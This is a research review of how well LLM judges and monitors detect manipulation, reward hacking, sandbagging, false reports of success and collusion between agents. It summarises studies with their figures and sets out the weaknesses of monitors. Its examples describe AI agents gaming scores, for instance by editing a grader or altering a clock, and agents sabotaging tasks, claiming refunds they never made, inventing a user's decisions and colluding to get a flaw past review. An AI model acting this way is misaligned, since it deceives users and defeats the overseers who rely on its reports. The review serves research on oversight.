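Under-investigation means the judge stops investigating too soon. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 rows and analysed that instead. The judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness when it had no note, but when it was given a note claiming success, it never looked at the real records and gave the work 95.

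Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. The other two judges' reversals were spread more evenly over the three kinds. Three language models sorted the reversals by majority vote and were given both the note and the right answer, so these shares also depend on LLM judges.

The two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate. They may have used the extra steps to justify the note, or difficult runs may just take longer to check and leave more room for doubt.

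All these judges ruled on task success or types of error, not on manipulation, deception or hostile intent, so applying the results to judges of intent is an inference. One case suggests how the results might carry over. An agent had described a museum's erhu, a Chinese fiddle, as a "huqin", the name of the instrument family it belongs to. The judge found the same facts both times, but it accepted the description as close enough without a note and rejected it as incorrect with one. A judge could similarly read the letting agent's last sentence as either kindness or pressure.

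A judge of intent also has less to check than one that can count database records, so an assertion should influence it more. But it may take more to make models accuse a person of dishonesty than to make them fail a piece of work. GPT-4.1, for example, still judged nearly all hotel reviews truthful after a warning about deception, although a warning is weaker than an expert's assertion.

### Telling the judge to ignore the note

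Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. Without a remedy, false notes in this test overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, and accurate notes corrected 30% of its wrong ones.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
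| A demand for evidence on every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second check of "failure" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best against false notes, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an unfamiliar kind. Some of the lost corrections did not reflect better judging. Across the four judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a decisive new check, while others came from rereading the same evidence or deferring to a note that happened to be right.

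Whether deference is a fault also depends on how reliable the notes are. In the main experiment the note always contradicted the judge, so the note was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was 24% to 30% of the time. If a reviewer were instead right 90% of the time, independently of the judge, and Opus deferred as readily as it did here, the reviewer's notes would correct about 14% of all Opus's verdicts and turn about 3% from right to wrong. A cheap first screen for rare misconduct is much less reliable than such a reviewer because most of its flags are false, and a second judge that is told about those flags may repeat the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

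## Comparisons with human raters

A judge's agreement with human labels depends on who supplies the labels and which texts they read. Akbulut and colleagues used a judge to search chatbot replies for manipulative cues. It agreed with people on 95% of one set of replies but only 57% of another.

### Professors and laypeople

For the first set, the team collected clear examples of replies with and without each of the eight cues. Two to five university professors who study manipulation, deception, persuasion or influence labelled them. Against these labels, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, precision of 0.928 and recall of 0.938. If these figures pool all the cues, about 39% of the examples contained the cue in question, and the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the others.

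The second set was meant to be difficult. For each cue, the team took up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which gave them many real cues and borderline cases but no obviously innocent replies. Two laypeople then labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. Measured against their labels, the updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699.

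Both the texts and the raters changed between the two tests, so either could explain the drop. To separate the two causes, the team had experts label a small number of the difficult replies too. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople.

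Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do, though conservatively. But an alpha of 0.15 is barely better than chance, and with so few replies, the gap between the two figures could be luck. All the raters seem to have disagreed on the difficult replies.

The people a judge should match depend on what the judge is used for. A company that wants to know which messages its customers will find manipulative should ask customers. DeepMind's judge applies a technical definition, so people who know that definition well are a better standard for it.

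### Whether the judge was conservative

A conservative judge flags fewer texts than the raters do. Alpha can't show whether a judge is conservative, because it measures disagreement but not its direction. Recall on the difficult set would help, but Akbulut and colleagues report only accuracy and precision for that set.

Those two figures still narrow the possibilities. If the judge flagged 60 of every 100 difficult replies, a precision of 0.699 means that the laypeople agreed with about 42 of those flags and rejected 18. An accuracy of 0.573 means that the judge also passed about 25 replies in which the laypeople saw a cue. The laypeople would then have found cues in about 67 replies, so the judge would be more conservative than they were.

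By the same calculation, the judge flagged fewer replies than the laypeople did unless it flagged more than about 71% of the set. Above that rate, its flags would have matched the laypeople's labels less often than flags assigned at random. So "conservative" is a reasonable description if the judge had any skill on these replies, but only in comparison with laypeople and only on replies that an earlier judge had found suspicious. On the clear examples, it flagged almost exactly as many replies as the professors did.

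Neither set shows how the judge treats ordinary conversation. Better evidence comes from dialogues in which a model tried only to help a simulated participant reach a decision. The judge found at least one cue in 1.9% of the model's replies, so its false-positive rate there was below 2% even if every flag was wrong.

The share of ordinary replies flagged is much lower than the clear examples would suggest. A judge that wrongly found each of eight cues 4.6% of the time, independently, would flag about 31% of innocent replies, so the ordinary replies must have been easier to classify than the professors' innocent examples. Among the flags that remained, creating doubt about information from other people, institutions or the media was relatively common. Fair criticism of a source could easily be mistaken for this cue.

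### How much people agree about manipulation

When human raters disagree with each other, a language-model judge can hardly be expected to agree with them all. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5.

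The raters gave the same manipulation rating in only six of the 17 cases, but alpha was 0.61 because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a small disagreement. In this small sample, they agreed more on how far the chatbot had pursued a hidden incentive, with 13 identical ratings and an alpha of 0.80. When they named the tactic used in each of 98 chatbot turns, alpha was 0.47.

An LLM judge with the same instructions produced ratings that correlated with the human ones at 0.57. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's ratings were higher or lower than people's overall. In the conditions with a hidden incentive, the judge under-attributed pursuit of that incentive, rating it at 2.17 on average, compared with 4.54 for people. A user who flagged every conversation the judge scored at 3 or more would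 probably have missed most of the conversations in these conditions.

Experts can differ so much that the same model judge looks too suspicious compared with one and slightly too trusting compared with another. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to look for harm in counselling dialogues between a simulated client and a chatbot. The harms included gaslighting, blaming the client and making the client dependent. Two experts judged 100 of the dialogues without seeing the model's verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall, and leave out dialogues on which an expert was neutral.

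| Standard | Dialogues | Harmful by this standard | Flagged by the judge | Not harmful, but flagged | Harmful, but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 91 | 82 | 80 | 5 of 9 | 7 |
| Expert B | 90 | 67 | 77 | 14 of 23 | 4 |
| Both experts say "harmful" | 86 | 62 | 75 | 16 of 24 | 3 |

The judge flagged slightly fewer dialogues than expert A and ten more than expert B. If a dialogue counts as harmful only when both experts find harm, the judge appears to over-flag by even more, although its verdicts are the same.

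Lee and colleagues describe the judge's alignment with the experts as strong. The judge agreed with expert A on 87% of the dialogues, but a judge that flagged every dialogue would have agreed on 90%. The false-positive rates of more than half are also unlikely to hold for other sets of dialogues. These dialogues came from a search that kept revising the client's messages until this same judge found harm or the search ran out of attempts. This search tends to collect dialogues the judge wrongly flagged along with real failures.

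Another possible standard is the text's effect on its reader. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all 1,035 conversations with detection prompts from earlier research, including *MentalManip*. With the *MentalManip* prompt, its verdicts had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far people's beliefs moved. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. An attempt at manipulation can fail, so neither result shows that the judges were wrong.

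### Judges that agree with each other

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, show a problem with trusting the verdicts shared by two model judges when people disagree. They used software to condense advertisements and news articles into one-sentence claims, for example that renewable energy isn't truly sustainable because it depends on fossil fuels. Two of the co-authors then decided whether each claim could plausibly serve as a disinformation narrative. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B did the same task, each in four personas, such as a fact-checker and an investigative journalist.

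The table shows the share of claims that each rated "yes". The two methods group the material differently before summarising it.

| Source of the claims | Claims | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, method 1 | 186 | 66% | 58% | 71% | 61% |
| Advertisements, method 2 | 232 | 58% | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| News, method 1 | 231 | 66% | 53% | 79% | 75% |
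| News, method 2 | 392 | 54% | 40% | 68% | 64% |

Gemma gave more yes answers than either annotator in every set, while Qwen did so only for the news claims. The models also agreed with each other much more closely (a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83) than the annotators did (0.50 to 0.58). Their shared standard for disinformation differed from the annotators', so one model confirming the other's flag is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion.

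Agreement between the models' majority and the annotators was 0.53 to 0.64, as high as the agreement between the two annotators, but it was measured on easier claims. A majority of two people has to be unanimous, so the comparison with the models excludes every claim on which the annotators differed, while the annotators' own figure includes those claims.

The guidelines may have contributed to the extra flags. They covered any claim that *could* function as disinformation, including claims that mislead by omission. A model that applies them literally will flag a lot of ordinary political argument.

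Judges from different companies don't always agree. When Lee and colleagues gave the counselling dialogues to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it matched GPT-4o-mini's verdicts only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on which chatbot had played the counsellor. The search that found these dialogues had used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as its target, so it may have found many that only GPT-4o-mini rates as harmful.

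Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, take a more favourable view of LLM judges. They repeated 14 text-classification tasks from political science, on subjects such as negative campaigning and moral rhetoric. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled 100 texts per task, using the same instructions. The coders were the authors, all PhD students, and they did not discuss difficult cases.

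On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had 0.29 to 0.44. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the coders. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, they matched one coder's label about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed.

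Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague instructions, so a mismatch with a human label isn't necessarily the model's error. Their test of clearer instructions supports this: more explicit rules raised the coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 on a task about how leaders discuss an adversary's domestic politics. Most of the recent models also improved, but two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions.

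This doesn't contradict the disinformation study, because Nakamura and colleagues measured how often models and people differ, while over-attribution concerns the direction in which they differ. Their results are also compatible with the models sharing a leaning. On texts that split the human coders, the models' average disagreement was about what two dissenters among the 13 models would produce, so the models were less divided than the people. If most of them leaned towards "yes" on such texts, they would inflate the total number of "yes" verdicts, even though a reasonable person could defend each one.

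### Agreement and prevalence

A judge can agree well with people and still greatly overstate how common manipulation is. Suppose that people find manipulation in 100 of 1,000 texts, and two invented judges read the same texts:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative texts flagged, of 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Innocent texts flagged, of 900 | 90 | 50 |
| All texts flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
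| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Apparent prevalence | 18% | 10% |

Each judge disagrees with the human raters on 100 texts. Judge 2's misses and false alarms cancel out, so it reports the right prevalence even though half its flags are wrong. Of Judge 1's 100 errors, 90 are false alarms, so it reports nearly twice the true prevalence. Judge 1 also has the higher alpha, so a researcher choosing on agreement alone would pick it. An analyst who knows a judge's miss and false-alarm rates can correct its prevalence estimate, but a single agreement score doesn't provide those rates.

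Raw agreement, like accuracy, looks better when few texts are positive. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed more than 85% of the time on these tasks, but alpha was below 0.45.

*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) compared how three trained annotators and six models labelled 1,698 texts about homelessness from social media, news and council meetings. One label, "not in my backyard", marks opposition to having housing or services for homeless people nearby. On average, the models applied this label to 11.5 percentage points more of the texts than the annotators did. The excess ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4 to 27.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

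Even a small excess matters for a rare label. The analysis includes 42 texts that the annotators marked as opposition. If they marked no others, the true share was about 2.5%, and GPT-4.1's excess of 4 percentage points means it reported well over twice as much opposition as there was. The usual accuracy scores barely reflected such differences. Qwen's average F1 score, with examples in the prompt, was about a quarter lower than GPT-4.1's, but its excess was seven times as large.

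Karr and colleagues looked for the cause in 117 texts that at least three of the six models wrongly labelled as opposition. About 90% of these texts used words for housing or homelessness, compared with 72% of the texts that the models correctly labelled as not expressing opposition. A third contained a question mark, compared with a tenth of the correctly labelled texts. Only 8.5% contained a verb of opposition, half the rate in texts that did express opposition. One commenter supported affordable housing and complained that nobody would give up their own backyard to get it. Five of the six models labelled this comment as opposition.

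Karr and colleagues conclude that the models use housing words and questions as proxies for opposition. These cues have some value, since they appear about as often in texts that express real opposition (93% and 31%). But they also appear in many other texts, and the models don't seem to account for what the writer wants.

### Confidence in false flags

False flags would do less harm if judges assigned them lower confidence, because users could then ignore low-confidence flags. Judge 1 in the table above raised 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If its confidence is distributed the same way in both groups, a threshold that removes half the flags removes 45 of each, and half of the remaining flags are still wrong. A higher threshold improves precision only if confidence tends to be lower on the false flags.

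In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference in models' confidence between right and wrong judgments on a web search task. Four small open models judged whether passages were relevant to a query, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen label. On one collection, Gemma's average was 0.989 when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 0.987 when it was right. The largest gap for any model on either collection was about 0.04.

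Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages, then swapped the order and asked again. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model changed its choice, its confidence was above 0.95 both times.

These results may not carry over to manipulation, because the models are small and judging relevance doesn't involve judging motive. The probability of a label is also different from the confidence a model states in words. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, stated confidence helped identify one model's wrong rejections but was useless for another's, so whether confidence helps identify errors probably depends on the model.

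Akbulut et al. and Shen et al. checked their judges' verdicts and ratings but not the judges' confidence. The closest evidence on bad intent comes from Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detector, a trained classifier that often gave very high scores to harmless text that resembled prompt injections.

Agreement among several models might substitute for confidence. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers, because people often disagree about those texts too. This saves effort, but it won't catch errors that the models share. Upravitelev and colleagues also asked whether each disinformation claim matched a narrative on existing lists. For 49 of the news claims, all eight combinations of model and persona answered that the claim was disinformation on a relevant subject but matched none of the narratives shown. Neither annotator had given that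 answer for 22 of the 49. Some of those disagreements may have been about the lists rather than about whether the claim was disinformation, but unanimity among the models still did not reliably predict either annotator's answer.

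## Tests on records of AI agents at work

A monitor may read the full record of an agent's work to decide whether the agent cheated, sabotaged the task or lied about the outcome. The record includes the agent's commands and their results, its written reasoning and its final report. Researchers can often rerun the commands to find out what the agent did, so they depend less on human opinion than they do with film dialogue. Even so, some monitors flag about half of the honest work they read, while others accept a confident but false report of success.

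### Why honest failure is the hard case

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gives the example of an agent that has to check six orders against delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Three runs end with the same score:

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders but made mistakes in three, then marked all six complete | 100% | 50% |
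| Recorded three orders, then marked all six complete | 100% | 50% |
| Recorded three orders, then removed the other three from the list | 100% | 50% |

The agent that made mistakes failed honestly. The other two were reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task. The gap between score and real progress is the same in every run, so a monitor has to work out how the gap arose. The final report may not help, because the agent that shortened its list can truthfully report that every order on it is complete, while the honest agent's report overstates its accuracy.

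Ordinary failures are far more common than reward hacking, so a monitor that treats every such gap as cheating will mostly accuse honest agents. Even a monitor that correctly identifies what an agent did may be wrong about why, because an agent that removes orders from a list may be confused rather than cheating.

### Correct answers that monitors flag

Yang and colleagues think it is often impossible to tell whether a bad answer comes from cheating or incompetence, so they designed AutoMonitor-Bench to avoid this problem. Its 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving response and an innocent one. Of these samples, 1,172 concern safety rules and permissions, 962 concern sycophancy and bias, and 876 concern specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is set or scored.

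For the gaming samples, the researchers added a temptation to each task, such as a bonus for finishing that day or a promise to trust the model's own report that its tests had passed. A response counted as innocent if it gave the correct answer anyway, so a false alarm on these samples means the judge accused a model that did its job properly.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70% across the 22 models tested. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The table shows results for four of the models when the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

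| Monitor | Safety: innocent flagged | Safety: missed | Sycophancy: innocent flagged | Sycophancy: missed | Gaming: innocent flagged | Gaming: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 49% | 25% | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 1% | 21% | 33% | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 6% | 18% | 24% | 55% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 14% | 14% | 49% | 47% | 38% |

On the gaming samples, these rates give a d′ of only 0.4 to 0.9, and all four models leaned towards flagging. On the sycophancy samples, the same models leaned slightly against flagging. The monitors probably saw the temptation as part of the task, which may have made even a correct response look suspicious.

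When the prompt also required quotations as evidence, the overall false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini, from 41% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 36% to 58% for Gemini, but fell slightly for Qwen. The prompt told the monitors to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for quotations encourages monitors to read too much into a text. But this prompt also told them to look for any "misbehavior-driven features", a vague phrase that could have raised the false-alarm rate by itself.

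Training can also make a monitor too suspicious. After Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on sycophantic answers to questions, it missed little of almost every kind of misbehaviour but flagged 64% to 93% of innocent responses. Training on insecure code had a narrower effect. The model caught all the insecure code in the test with a false-alarm rate of only 3%, but it missed 86% of the gaming in programming tasks.

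Rosu and Wang (2026) had a related problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* with an AI auditor that questions other models to uncover hidden behaviour. They tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they still had to include models with no planted behaviour in training to keep false positives low.

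### A direct test of cheating against honest failure

Kezendirane tested the hard case with the order-checking task, using four required orders and two irrelevant ones. To label a run, a program repeats every recorded action in a fresh copy of the environment and checks whether the agent removed a required order that it hadn't resolved, or marked an order complete without an entry citing that order's delivery records. The program then undoes any such action in the final state, recalculates the score, and counts the exploit as successful if the score falls. In the six-order example, this leaves the honest agent's score at 100% and lowers the other two agents' scores to 50%.

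A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs. They included 14 attempted exploits, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two runs, in which the agent had tried a different exploit.

The monitors received one of two prompts. The checklist prompt defined manipulation as the two known exploits and asked the monitor to list any it found before giving a score. The two-question prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress, and asked separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had manipulated the score.

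| Monitor | Prompt | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Checklist | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two questions | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Checklist | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two questions | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5. Kezendirane calculated the AUC using only the 29 honest failures in which the visible score was too high.

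Changing the prompt made the 8B monitor flag much less often but hardly changed how well it distinguished exploits from mistakes. The checklist prompt included the sentence "A failed task is not evidence of manipulation by itself" and listed wrong quantities and forgotten orders as honest mistakes. The 8B monitor still flagged more than half of the honest failures.

Extra information also made the 8B monitor flag more exploits and more honest failures. The results in the table come from monitors that were given a full log of the agent's actions and a summary of how each action changed the order list. With the checklist prompt and only the log, the 8B monitor caught 10 exploits and flagged 10 honest failures. When the summary was added, it caught 13 exploits and flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini caught six exploits with the summary, down from ten without it, and had one false alarm in both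 cases.

Gemini did better than the 8B monitor, but the samples are very small. With only 14 exploits, each one changes the detection rate by seven percentage points, and Gemini's rate of nine out of 14 has a 95% interval of 39% to 84%. With the two-question prompt, Gemini's AUC could plausibly lie between 0.66 and 0.93, and the 8B monitor's between 0.53 and 0.77. Gemini could also do the task itself in nine of ten attempts, and the 8B model in two of ten. This ability may have helped Gemini recognise honest mistakes, but the two models differ in many other ways.

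The two fixed rules were the most accurate, which isn't surprising because they closely match the definitions behind the labels. Still, their accuracy shows that an LLM monitor adds little when somebody can write down exactly what an exploit looks like.

### False alarms on successful work

The 8B monitor with the checklist prompt also flagged four of the nine honest successes. Kezendirane followed this up with 300 runs by a smaller agent, which included 113 honest successes and 162 honest failures. The 8B monitor flagged 35% of these successes and 48% of these failures with the checklist prompt, and 26% and 30% with the two-question prompt.

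In 160 of the 162 failures, the visible score understated the agent's real progress because the agent had done some of the work without marking it complete, so inflated scores can't explain the false alarms. The monitor seems to have treated ordinary work as suspicious, and slightly more so when something went wrong.

The two-question prompt had produced no false alarms on the 35 honest failures in the earlier runs. The monitor and prompt hadn't changed, but the new runs came from a different agent with clearer tool descriptions and three required orders instead of four. A false-alarm rate measured on one agent may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another. Only four of the new runs contained one of the known exploits, which is too few to measure how well the monitor detects cheating.

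### An exploit the instructions did not name

Kezendirane also wrote scripts that inflated the score in a way no prompt mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two orders from another batch to its list and finishes those too, its score rises to 67%, even though it has done no more of the required work.

In a follow-up test, the 8B monitor saw only the log and flagged all 25 runs in which the agent had padded the list with extra orders. It flagged none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But all 25 of its explanations claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had added orders. A reviewer who checked these explanations against the log would find the accusation false and might dismiss a correct flag. When the monitor also saw the summary of changes, it still flagged every padded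 run, but it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs too.

Gemini flagged none of the 25 padded runs with either prompt, although 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders. It usually described the agent's actions correctly and classified the run as incomplete work. The checklist prompt required that classification because it covered only two kinds of manipulation, but the two-question prompt did not require it, since finishing irrelevant orders raises the score without advancing the required ones.

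Gemini may have missed how the extra orders affected the score, but its charitable reading has some support. In the 300 runs, the small agent tried the same thing nine times without being told to, and eight of those attempts failed to raise its score. That looks more like confusion than a plan to cheat.

Given the two-question prompt and only the log, Gemini flagged seven of the 25 honest runs in the follow-up test, compared with three of 35 honest failures earlier. It therefore flagged agents that had made mistakes more often than agents that had padded their lists. All the padded runs came from one script, so their 25 similar results are weaker evidence than 25 independent cases would be.

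### METR's records and the rerun

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on longer and more varied work. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks. Staff and contractors confirmed that 1,014 of the runs were innocent, and METR used only reviewed runs to test the monitors. Each monitor looked for either reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10.

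METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of innocent runs. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. These figures give d′ values of about 2.8 and 2.4, respectively, far higher than on the gaming samples in AutoMonitor-Bench.

METR set the false-positive rate at 5%, so that figure doesn't show how many innocent runs the monitors would have flagged if asked for a simple yes or no. Many monitors also gave mostly scores of 0 or 10, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. METR reports one false-positive rate for all innocent runs, so the rate for honest failures may have been higher.

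The monitors also had some easy cases. One agent, told to make a program run faster, altered the computer's clock so that the program appeared to finish a thousand times sooner. The o4-mini monitor nonetheless gave this run a score of 0 and praised its improvements as valid. METR found no severe sandbagging that arose naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks. Another model then edited the agent's reasoning to hide the instruction, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The edited reasoning still stated the intent to sabotage, and the monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the reasoning from them.

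Some natural cases are more ambiguous. METR found 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. One agent stopped after using about half of its token budget, without reaching 90% accuracy on a task that other models and people had completed. It may have been hiding its ability or run out of ideas. METR labels this behaviour because it deserves investigation, but warns that the reason could be entirely innocent.

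In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with METR's original prompt. Their monitors included GPT-5, which was also in the first test, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the records, so the test doesn't measure how well they could do it.

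OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts GPT-5's detection of reward hacking at 98% and detection of sandbagging at 71% to 81%. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so a newer model can't explain the rise from 87%. The rerun may have used a different selection of runs. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the difference is at most about 11 runs.

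Every monitor recognised one flagrant case, in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. Catching less obvious cases requires a lower threshold for flagging a run, and Hall and Thompson found that false alarms increased as they tried to catch more of the misconduct. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. That ratio would arise at a 5% false-positive rate if roughly 3% to 4% of runs contained misconduct.

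Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are unsuitable where nearly every case of misconduct must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. These estimates still need correcting for false alarms, which can more than double them when misconduct is rare.

Monitors can also accept an agent's account of itself too readily. Hall and Thompson quote METR, which warned in a later investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reviewing.

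### Agents that wrongly report success

An airline's AI agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of 9,876 records from a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes and 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The rest were unclear.

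Five LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the agent had completed the task in about 300 of these records. The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUC of only 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task requirements didn't improve on that.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to agents that claimed success than to those that admitted failure. But when Advani removed the agent's closing message, Sonnet's AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, so that message can't be the whole cause.

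All five judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes with each of Advani's five main prompts. If a company investigated the highest-scoring runs first, agents that had admitted failure would mostly come before those that had concealed it. The judges only had to say whether the task was complete, and an admission of failure is good evidence that it wasn't, so the higher scores aren't over-attribution of bad intent.

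On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges' best AUC was 0.54, which Advani counts as another failure. But this test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges again judged only whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had not done so in either group, so a judge that answered correctly every time with equal confidence would have an AUC of 0.5.

Advani recommends a simple classifier trained on word frequencies, which reached an AUC of about 0.83 on the customer-service records. The paper also reports that the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair because the reported precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even if every flag had been correct, the judge would have caught only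 about 21% of the false successes by flagging 10% of its runs.

### Instructions that make allowance for incompetence

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for false claims of success and weakened safety checks in 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was instructed to count a claim as overselling if it would mislead a reasonable user, even if the agent hadn't lied on purpose. The judge could call a case severe for its consequences or for flagrant conduct, but it had to disregard incompetence.

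The instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* treat a false claim as a mistake if the agent had some basis for it, such as a test summary that it misread. If the record contains no basis, the claim counts as fabrication. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented a specific choice for each question and saved these choices as the user's decisions. The instructions classify this as severe. A judge can apply the rule by checking the record, but this doesn't settle whether the agent knew that the choices were invented.

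To reduce false positives while refining the judge's instructions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case for innocence in every session flagged as severe and then decide whether to overturn the verdict, and people reviewed the disagreements. The final judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of those from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. Zhang doesn't report how often the judge was wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases it found in the public collection.

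## Tests on messages between AI agents

Teams of AI agents divide up work by sending each other messages, and a monitor can check both the messages and the agents' actions. It usually looks for collusion, in which some agents secretly work together against the team's goal. How often it flags honest agents depends heavily on its prompt. In one card game, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every honest session when it had only a general instruction, and none when its prompt described the cheating and gave examples.

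### Why teamwork resembles collusion

Messages between agents are often terse. In *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents divided up software tasks, and one wrote only that it "proposes to take ISSUE-0001::triage due to lowest cost and skill match". A judge can see which task the agent wants but can't tell from the message alone whether its stated reasons are true.

Longer messages can be just as hard to classify. In a simulated classroom, an agent with ordinary instructions wrote privately to another, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" A different agent, instructed to favour itself and a partner, suggested nudging the others towards making posters "so we stay clear of the heavy poster work". Both agents were privately settling who would do what. The remark about heavy work reveals a selfish motive, but a more careful agent would have left it out.

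Role instructions add to the difficulty. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) staged a code review in which one agent submitted code with a security flaw. The reviewer, which was colluding with that agent, commented only on matters such as naming and documentation so that the flaw would get through. An honest reviewer who had missed the flaw could have written the same comments.

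The judge in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) has more context, because its prompt includes the operator's instructions to the agent. In one version of the prompt, the judge has to predict whether the agent will break a rule against sharing a protected value. The warning signs listed in that version include the agent accepting another agent's reasons or claims of authority, but agents that cooperate well routinely accept each other's reasons.

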